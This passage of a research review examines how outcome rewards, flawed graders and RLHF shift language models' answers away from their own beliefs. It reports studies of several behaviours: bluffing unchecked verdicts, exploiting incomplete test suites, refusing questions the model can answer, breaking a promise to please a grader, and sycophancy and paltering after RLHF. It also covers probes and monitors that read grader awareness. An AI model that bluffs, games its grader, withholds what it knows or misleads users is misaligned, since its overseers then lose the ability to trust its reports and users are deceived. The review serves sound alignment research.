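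The forecasting studies compare outputs and don't run this test. The trained models from Chandak and colleagues and from *Future-as-Label* are public, as are the Qwen3 models they started from, so researchers could make a first comparison without any new training. They would still need the random-reward control to find out whether the outcomes themselves caused a change.

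## Check whether the grader can be satisfied without the truth

Whether an event happens doesn't depend on what a forecaster wrote. Many other checks used in training are less complete and can accept wrong answers. For example, a test suite runs a program on only some inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. Because the reward then depends on the grader's acceptance, a model could learn a third feature alongside belief and human opinion, a grader feature that tracks whether an automatic grader would accept an answer.

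Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 are correct. All 800 pass the tests, but so do 50 of the 200 faulty ones. Rewarding programs that pass is therefore the same as rewarding correct programs in 950 cases. In the other 50, the model is rewarded for a faulty program that passes. These 50 are like the questions on which the model's beliefs and human opinion differ, because only cases where two features disagree can make the reward favour one over the other.

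### A claim that pays without proof

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this kind of reward teaches a model to bluff. Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal can be derived. A model that answers "derivable" should give a proof. A model that answers "underivable" should list everything that can be derived, and a program checks that the list is complete and leaves out the goal.

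In a second task, the model judges short Python functions, half of which contain a planted bug. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. A program checks this by running a correct version of the function on the same input. The model can also answer "correct", but the reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is true.

The reward is $b$ for an unchecked verdict, which is either "correct" or a claim of "derivable" without a valid proof. The reward for "buggy" or "underivable" is $r$ with a valid certificate (the counterexample or the complete list) and zero if the certificate fails. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always receives $b$. The honest verdict receives $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that its certificate is valid.

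If $q$ is now the probability of the honest verdict, the pull towards honesty on one such item is $q(1-q)(pr-b)$, which is positive when $pr > b$. The starting model for Datalog puzzles with two-level proofs had $p = 0.77$. If $b$ were 1, $r$ would have to exceed $1/0.77$, or about 1.30. Bottman and Oblomkov set $b$ to 0.6 on Datalog, so $r$ only has to exceed about 0.78.

The rate $p$ measures how often the model can prove its verdict, which can be lower than how often it knows the right one. Before reinforcement learning, this model called about 99 per cent of underivable puzzles underivable, but only 77 per cent of its lists were valid. A model can therefore earn more reward by contradicting its belief even when that belief is almost perfectly accurate.

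### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The comparison of $pr$ with $b$ leaves out the items on which the unchecked verdict is right. Correct programs reward the answer "correct", and because the model uses the same verdict for all programs, learning to give it on correct ones also makes it more likely on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add the two effects together. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

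$$W_t(\tilde{p}r - b) - sW_o c > 0$$

The first term is the push from the items on which bluffing is possible, and the second is the push from the others. $W_t$ and $W_o$ add up $q(1-q)$ over each group, so an item on which the model always gives the same verdict counts for nothing. $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate with the same weighting. On the second group, $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on that group moves the verdict on the first, relative to an update within the first group. Dividing through by $W_t b$ turns this into a condition on the payments: $\tilde{p}r/b$ must be greater than $1 + \kappa$, with

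$$\kappa = \frac{sW_o c}{W_t b}$$

So $\kappa$ is the extra margin needed to overcome the push from items on which the unchecked verdict is right. For one of the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04, $s$ was 0.89 and $c$ equalled $b$, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was 0.67, so $r$ had to be at least about 2.9 times $b$ for honesty to rise from the first step. Once the model had settled on its verdicts for correct programs, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ would fall towards zero. With the model's ordinary success rate of 0.735, $r$ would then need to be only about 1.4 times $b$.

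In a run between those two ratios, the model should first become less honest and then recover. The table gives the results for both code models, with $pr/b$ calculated from each model's success rate before reinforcement learning. In each pair of figures, the Qwen model is first and Phi-3.5-mini is second.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy (%) | Correct programs called correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
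| Before training | 66 / 65 | 80 / 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 / 49 | 97 / 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 / 66 | 79 / 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 / 87 | 45 / 52 |

At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model stopped calling any buggy programs buggy, then recovered to labelling 39 per cent of them correctly at step 100. Someone who stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had destroyed the model's honesty. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, which makes $\kappa$ zero, the initial drop did not occur. But by step 30 that model called every correct program buggy too.

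The last row shows that too large a reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs makes the model call correct programs buggy too. The formula put the upper limit for $pr/b$ at about 2.2 for both models, and this error appeared between 2 and 3. The researchers count "buggy" as the honest verdict on a buggy program, but a model above the limit may be giving that verdict regardless of what it believes.

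Bottman and Oblomkov defined collapse as at most 20 per cent honest verdicts. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, while most runs with $pr/b$ well below 1 did. The models were small, and there was often only one run at a given ratio. The training also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that including it would move the threshold for the 0.77 model to $r = b$, but they didn't train with it.

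The danger comes from rewarding unchecked claims. On Datalog, rewarding only valid certificates kept the models 90 to 99.5 per cent honest throughout. A developer who can't avoid rewarding an unchecked claim can at least measure $p$ easily before training, by sampling honest attempts and counting how many the checker accepts.

### The checker against a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov separated the effect of the check from that of the average reward with a control they called a lottery. It gave the honest verdict a reward of $r$ at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. The lottery and the checker therefore had the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded better certificates.

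Just below the threshold, this made a large difference. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs trained with the checker fell to between 6 and 48 per cent honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent by step 160. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine checked runs, five ended at least 60 per cent honest, two collapsed, and two ended in between.

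The checked runs recovered because their certificates improved. In the four runs at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the current value of $pr/b$ to about 1.06. The researchers estimated that choosing easier puzzles explained about 1 point of a 12-point rise in valid certificates on the training puzzles. If bluffs replace the honest attempts before the certificates improve, the model has no honest attempts left to learn from, and the collapse appears to be permanent.

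A model's earlier training therefore affects how far a given reward makes its answers follow what it knows. On puzzles with three-level proofs, three runs at a ratio of 0.92 ended 20 to 47 per cent honest. When Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the same model with a reward for valid certificates alone, and then used exactly the same rewards as in those runs, three runs ended 78 to 82 per cent honest.

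### What a probe reads in a model that bluffs

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe classified 99 per cent of puzzles correctly. They then froze the probe and applied it to ten collapsed models that had been trained from the starting model and now called almost every puzzle derivable.

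The frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its original cutoff, which counts any score above zero as derivable, misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable puzzles. Their average score had risen to between 2 and 13, though the derivable puzzles still scored higher, at 22 to 27. A probe refitted on each collapsed model was at least 97.5 per cent accurate.

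The model still had the belief, but the belief no longer determined its answer. Judging by the frozen probe's accuracy alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model had lost the belief, and AUROC alone would not have shown that the scores had shifted. The direction was still useful, unlike some that Nabi measured after GRPO.

The shift has more than one possible explanation. The starting model almost always answered truthfully, so a probe fitted to it could have learned a mixture of what was true and what the model was about to say. If so, the probe's score for every underivable case would have risen when the model began to say "derivable" every time. The remaining gap could then come from belief, or from the model being slightly less inclined to say "derivable" when it was false. Steering would help to separate these two explanations, but Bottman and Oblomkov only read the probe.

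The collapse also doesn't show that the belief feature lost influence in the sense of a smaller weight. Let $t$ be the belief reading, which is 1 for "derivable" and -1 for "underivable", and suppose the log-odds of answering "derivable" are

$$\alpha t + \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a general lean towards that answer. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, the log-odds are 4 and -4, and the model nearly always answers as it believes. If training raises $\gamma$ to 7, they become 11 and 3, and the model answers "derivable" about 95 per cent of the time even when it believes the opposite. Its belief still has the same weight as before.

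The measured coupling suggests that something like this happened. It was close to 1 on Datalog, which means that an update moved the verdict on all puzzles almost equally, as a change in $\gamma$ would. Such a change can distort measurements of salience by steering. In the example, a push that lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1 has its full effect but doesn't change the likelier answer, because the log-odds are still positive. An experimenter who counted only flipped answers would wrongly conclude that $\alpha$ had fallen, so they should also record the change in log-odds.

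People have no common opinion about these invented puzzles, so the result isn't evidence about whether a model's beliefs become more salient than human opinions. It does show that training with an automatic check can leave a belief readable while making the model's answers independent of it. Christiano worried about a different outcome, that beliefs might become hard to read.

### When a model withholds what it knows

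A faulty grader can also teach a model to say "I don't know" to problems it can solve. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school maths problems with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right 70 per cent of the time when it answered, so answering should score better on average than declining as long as the penalty is below $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3 points. When the penalty was four times that size, the model declined at least 99 per cent of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

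Yue and Vance (2026) found a more selective version of this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using another language model as the grader. Their reward gave one point for an accepted answer, none for a rejected one and half a point for "I don't know". Before training, Llama 3.1 8B knew the capitals of 187 former states in a test set, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 about other former states that it answered correctly, and a strict grader rejected 11 of those answers.

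After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the 187 capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked those words, it gave the right capital in 94 per cent of the cases it had refused. To confirm the cause, they edited a copy of the grader's verdicts at a more lenient setting. The model refused on 5 per cent of the test capitals when the edited verdicts accepted all 12 training answers, and on 90 per cent when they rejected all 12.

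With strict graders, the model refused most of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted, but few of the present-day capitals that the grader would have rejected. So it didn't simply learn to predict its grader. A grader feature may instead follow a rough rule about which kinds of answer get rejected, and a researcher who fits a probe to the grader's actual verdicts could miss the feature.

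Answer keys can have the same effect. On one question set, a key that accepted only short answers matching its wording rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right. After training with that key, Llama declined to answer 70 per cent of new questions and scored slightly worse than before.

Yue and Vance also tested how much a grader's knowledge of the answers helps on new questions. They rewarded some copies of the model for giving the answer that most of the untrained model's samples gave, whether or not it was right. These copies earned a true reward on new questions that was, on average, only 0.2 points out of 100 lower than that of copies trained with the answer key. Graders that had the correct answers added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

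Rewarding the model for giving its own most common answer would be a good extra control for the outcome hypothesis. This reward favors something close to the model's existing belief and contains no new information about the world. If it made the belief feature as salient as an outcome reward did, contact with real outcomes would not be the cause of the increase.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

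When the right answer is also the one the grader accepts, a model's behaviour in training can't show whether the model is optimising for correctness or for the grader's acceptance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the test on OpenAI's o3 checkpoints, which changes the model's beliefs about the grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

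Teaching a model one fact about the grader wasn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a coding style may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. The final test therefore uses invented documents to set the grader against another authority. The measure is

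$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$, and logit converts that rate into log-odds. In the first copy of the model, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, and in the second copy they change places. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also used this test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. In one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, they described the reverse. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. A late checkpoint did so 87 and 9 per cent of the time, so the gap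 in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority: the user, the grader or the company's leadership. The test identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

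The o3 result comes from a single training run. On the coding-style measure, the rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The change might also have occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, but the researchers examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted for it. There is good evidence that the model's idea of the grader gained influence during this run.

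Even so, the belief feature may not have lost influence. The late checkpoint sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was breaking its promise, so its belief about what it was doing was available and may even have influenced its choice. Training could strengthen both features relative to human opinion, with the grader feature having more influence when the two conflict.

### Finding the grader feature in the activations

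Reading the grader feature directly requires examples where correctness and acceptance differ. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) created such examples by training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete test suite that had three known loopholes. They used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked. By the end of training, 86 per cent of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests and 12 per cent passed the complete ones.

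The model became more accurate at identifying programs that failed the task, even as it submitted more of them. On a fixed set of programs that exploited the loopholes, the share of its reasoning that defended them as correct fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200, while the share that described them as wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent.

At step 200, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model whether fixed programs solved the task, whether a limited grader would accept them, and how a faulty program might pass. Two other language models scored the answers. For each question, the researchers took the difference between the average activations before high-scoring and low-scoring answers. These directions predicted the scores on new examples with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. Applying them to earlier checkpoints revealed all three signals well before frequent hacking began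 at about step 164.

These directions are not quite the belief and grader features, because the scores measured how clearly and specifically the model discussed correctness or acceptance, not which conclusion it reached. A detailed explanation of why a program was wrong scored as high as one of why it was right. The directions may therefore show that the model is thinking about correctness or about the grader, but not what it concluded.

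Removing all three directions from the activations did lower the share of programs that passed only the incomplete tests, by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy hardly changed when no grader was involved (0.61 before and 0.59 after). But the removal also made more programs fail the incomplete tests, so its effect wasn't limited to cheating.

When Beigi and colleagues corrected the reward by switching a model to the complete tests, its rate of cheating fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its ability to explain the loopholes hardly changed. After they restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, the model was cheating frequently again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that finishes its training with an accurate outcome reward may therefore still retain what it learned from an earlier, faulty one.

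Larger models show similar signals. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Showing that a representation is salient requires this kind of evidence.

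Detecting cheating is a different task from finding a model's grader feature. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that breaks activations into sparse features and trains a classifier on runs from a normal model and one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The classifier could succeed by recognising patterns typical of the fine-tuned model, without finding any representation of what a grader would accept. Deception probes trained on other data can also fail after ordinary outcome training.

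To include the grader in the control design, the experimenter needs a fourth label on every item, recording whether the grader would accept the answer. An set of 400 proposed answers could include 50 for each of the eight combinations of what the model believes, what people believe and what the grader accepts, which would make these three labels uncorrelated. The experimenter would also have to confirm that the model can predict the grader's verdict, since a mistake that neither the model nor its developers have noticed can't be part of the model's grader feature.

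## Run the same tests after training on human approval

The companion to the outcome hypothesis is that RLHF makes the approval feature more salient relative to the belief feature. If so, unlabelled searches and steering should both favour approval over belief more strongly after RLHF than before. More flattery in a model's answers wouldn't confirm this, because it could come from a general tendency to give pleasing answers.

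### How raters who want the truth can reward something else

Raters don't have to prefer falsehood for their ratings to favour it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater who values certain qualities in what an AI does but can only judge the qualities that seem to be there. In simplified notation, let $R_k$ be how much the rater values quality $k$, $f_k$ how much of it an answer really has, and $\hat{f}_k$ how much the rater believes it has. The answer's real worth and the rater's score are

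$$G = \sum_k f_k R_k, \qquad \hat{G} = \sum_k \hat{f}_k R_k$$

Suppose a rater values correctness at 3 and clarity at 1. One answer is correct but terse, with a clarity of 0.2, and the rater puts its correctness at only 0.5. It is really worth 3.2 but scores $1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$. Another answer is wrong but perfectly clear, and the rater puts its correctness at 0.8. It is really worth 1 but scores $2.4 + 1 = 3.4$. The wrong answer gets twice the reward, even though the rater cares three times as much about correctness as about clarity.

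Lang and Forré describe a real case in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If developers knew what the evaluators had believed, they could treat the reward as praise for grasping. They could then work out what the evaluators valued, as long as the evaluators' beliefs varied enough. For example, if a rater thinks every clear answer is correct, developers can't tell from that rater's scores how much of the reward was for clarity.

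An approval feature may therefore include a prediction of what the rater will conclude, much like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. How far the feature departs from the model's own beliefs depends on how often the raters are wrong. If raters could check every answer and cared only about correctness, RLHF would be a form of outcome training.

### When preference data increases agreement

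The best-studied way to win approval is sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which preference training increases sycophancy.

Take a prompt in which the user states a mistaken belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. With the usual penalty for drift, the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\tau r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the optimisation (the inverse of the drift penalty). Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\tau r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the answers that correct the user. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

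$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Under weak optimisation, the change is approximately $\tau p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. This has the same form as the pull between belief and human opinion, $q(1-q)(R_B - R_H)$. If the model almost never agrees with a mistake, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so a slightly biased reward barely affects it.

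Strong optimisation can make agreement more common even when it earns less reward on average, because $e^{\tau r}$ gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers earn 0.5 and the other 5 per cent, which are exceptionally charming, earn 4. Agreeing answers then average 0.675, less than corrections. If the model starts by agreeing 20 per cent of the time, optimising with $\tau = 0.1$ lowers this to 19.5 per cent, but $\tau = 1$ raises it to 28 per cent.

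Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters' comparisons. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the log-odds of a rater preferring one answer equal the difference in their rewards. Only pairs with one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$ can favour agreement as such. The bias on a prompt is the average over such pairs of

$$\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}$$

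where $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the reward model's assumption, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when this bias is positive.

The learned reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few very convincing corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that they choose it 99 per cent of the time. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and -4.60 in the tenth. Their average is -0.09, which favours correction, even though raters chose agreement in 54 per cent of all the comparisons.

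When the choices don't fit the assumption exactly, the result is guaranteed only if the bias exceeds a margin for error. If the reward model's predicted preferences are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a bias above about 0.22 guarantees the result. In a set of identical pairs, a bias of 0.22 means that raters choose agreement about 56 per cent of the time.

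Balancing the topics in the data doesn't remove the bias. Raters could prefer agreement with users on both sides of a political question, and the reward model would then reward agreement whatever the user thinks. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and favor the answer that matches their own view. The second cause should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, so they conjecture, but did not test, that using separate raters would make models less sycophantic.

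Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with $\tau = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.46, which returns agreement to its original 20 per cent. The resulting policy is closer to the ordinary RLHF model than any other policy that doesn't increase agreement. In practice, developers would use a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They would need to reliably detect agreement and identify false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but didn't train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy.

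They measured how often rewards are higher for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. They added pressure from the user to factual questions, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge asking whether the model was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

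The reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts and agreeing with them on the rest. To test the reward's effect, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Over the whole set, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its counterpart without RLHF. RLHF can therefore push a model towards or away from the user's view, depending on the prompt and the comparisons the reward was based on.

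### What models do after RLHF

Much of this work builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which used both kinds of pressure from the user. According to Shapira and colleagues, the paper found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The base Llama model that Canavan and colleagues tested was already easily swayed by a professor's answer, so RLHF may strengthen a tendency that pretraining created.

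In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One version used a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another used one that had learned from general chatbot preferences. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each.

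They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, giving them three minutes per answer and ten per program. The raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements. Their approval rose in all three experiments, but the models' accuracy barely changed. Arrows in the table show the change from before to after RLHF.

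| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

On the reading task, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained on the programming task wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that raters tried. The programming experiment resembles training with an incomplete automatic grader, because no person supplied the reward during training.

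Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. In their December 2025 post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code, which they think may explain much of the effect. The bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though in a forum copy of the post they describe their own evidence as not comprehensive. The human study still shows that people found these particular models' mistakes harder to spot, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

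When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This comparison would be very useful here if the same doubts didn't apply to it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating what a model believes from what it asserts. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the main test, an assistant helps a customer shop. The assistant can see a table of product features, but the customer sees only the prices and asks about a particular feature. In different versions of each scenario, the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry blank. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

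| What the table shows | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| The entry is blank | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

They also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between those probabilities and the assistant's claims. It is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

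The index can't show whether belief lost influence, though, because a stronger general lean towards positive claims would also weaken the correlation. The table helps to separate the two explanations. Before RLHF, the log-odds of a positive claim were 1.95 when the product had the feature and -2.01 when it didn't, a difference of 3.96. Afterwards they were 3.79 and 0.75, a difference of 3.04. The facts therefore lost about a quarter of their influence on this scale, but the midpoint between the two cases rose by 2.3, and this general lean towards positive claims produced most of the new false ones.

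Other answers misled the customer using only statements that were literally true, which is called paltering. An assistant might, for example, praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. Paltering became more common and more harmful after RLHF. An answer with paltering lowered the value of the customer's choice by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 after. A truth probe applied to each sentence would not detect paltering, so tests of an approval-trained model should ask directly about whatever the answer left out.

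### What changes inside the model

The clearest evidence from inside the models suggests that the truth direction survives ordinary post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT models, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct models, which had gone through all of their developers' post-training stages. The paper doesn't list those stages, and the SFT models came from other developers rather than being earlier checkpoints of the Instruct models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

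The researchers subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones to find a truth direction in each model. These directions were very similar. On six sets of statements about topics such as which country a city is in, probes fitted to the base Llama model classified the Instruct model's activations with an average accuracy of 93.2 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for probes fitted to the Instruct model itself.

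The direction still influenced answers after training on human approval. The researchers steered each model along it to change the model's verdict on a statement, and measured the shift as a share of the largest possible shift. With each model's own direction, the shift averaged 0.74 in the base Llama model and 0.76 in the Instruct model. The base model's direction worked just as well in the Instruct model, at 0.78.

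The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues found the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which controls whether a model refuses to answer. When they added the Instruct model's own direction, it refused every harmless request in the test. It refused only 8 per cent with the base model's direction, but 98 per cent with the SFT model's. Much of the change from the base model could therefore have come from imitating example answers rather than human feedback.

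So post-training can create or reshape a direction for a behaviour that developers want while leaving the truth direction largely intact. This is evidence against the idea that RLHF erases belief or makes it unreadable. We learn less about relative salience, because people and models agree on the statements used, so the direction could represent human opinion. The researchers also asked for a plain verdict on each statement, with no user to please, and didn't measure an approval feature.

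In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure. System prompts told the model to act as a character who agreed with people out of warmth, one who agreed and flattered them to win approval, or one who agreed to avoid conflict. A fourth prompt was neutral. The model's activations for the four conditions were perfectly separable, while a classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8 per cent of the time.

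Of the sycophantic characters, the conflict-avoiding one had the activations closest to the model's own under a neutral prompt in 84.7 per cent of cases, and the flatterer in only 6.8 per cent. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF makes models avoid conflict by default instead of seeking approval. If they are right, a probe built from flattering answers could miss conflict avoidance, the most important feature.

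There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The comparison allowed only the three sycophantic characters, so even an honest model would have been closest to one of them. The conflict-avoiding character may have been closest only because its prompt changed the activations least. The neutral activations also formed a cluster completely separate from that character's. The main analysis covers one trained model and doesn't compare it with its base version, so the link to RLHF is a conjecture.

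The study is more useful as a warning about measurement. The three kinds of agreement shared one strong direction and differed in weaker ones. Adding the flatterer's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the change in behaviour, but removing them from a run with the flattering prompt had almost no effect. An approval feature could therefore be able to control a model's answers without being necessary for them, and an experimenter who only removed it might wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

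A direct test of the approval hypothesis requires a probe that detects approval but not truth. The experimenter could balance 400 answers as for the grader feature, with 50 for each combination of true or false, liked or disliked by raters who haven't seen the answer key, and consistent or inconsistent with what most people think. The experimenter would then run the searches and steering on the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and at several points during RLHF.

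Under the theory, whether RLHF makes approval or belief more salient depends on the raters, so the experiment should include two RLHF copies of the model. One would be trained on ratings from people who have the answer key, and the other on ratings from people who don't. If approval gained salience over belief only in the second copy, the raters' mistakes would be the cause. If this happened in both copies, being rated by people would be enough to cause it.

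### Whether an outcome reward undoes the effect

Rewarding correct verdicts should in principle reverse the pull towards agreement. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to resist a mathematical form of sycophancy, in which a model asked to prove a false theorem produces a confident proof. They took 3,026 statements from mathematical papers and made a subtly corrupted version of each. They trained the model with GRPO, giving it one point for correctly labelling a statement true or false, and then tested it on 200 new pairs.

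The share of true mathematical statements that the model called false rose from 38.5 per cent before training to 51.5 per cent after it. This rise may be less alarming than it looks, because before training the model often ran out of space without giving a verdict. The full breakdown, worked out from the paper's figures, shows how much difference this makes.

| Verdict (% of statements) | True statements, before | True statements, after | False statements, before | False statements, after |
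|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 21.0 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 20.5 |
| "False" | 38.5 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 79.0 |
| No verdict | 40.5 | 0 | 35.5 | 0.5 |

Among the true statements that received a verdict, the share called false fell from about 65 to 51.5 per cent after training. Among the false statements, it rose from about 59 to 79 per cent. The model went from being unable to distinguish true statements from false ones to doing so moderately well. The share of all verdicts that were "false" rose only slightly, from about 62 to 65 per cent, although Cheng and colleagues describe the model as having become more sceptical. The comparison is imperfect because the statements that received no verdict before training may have been harder.

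The model's remaining lean towards answering "false" is a serious problem. It called both versions false in about 90 of the 200 pairs. If only 1 per cent of the statements in a body of mathematics were wrong, about 1.5 per cent of the model's "false" verdicts would be correct.

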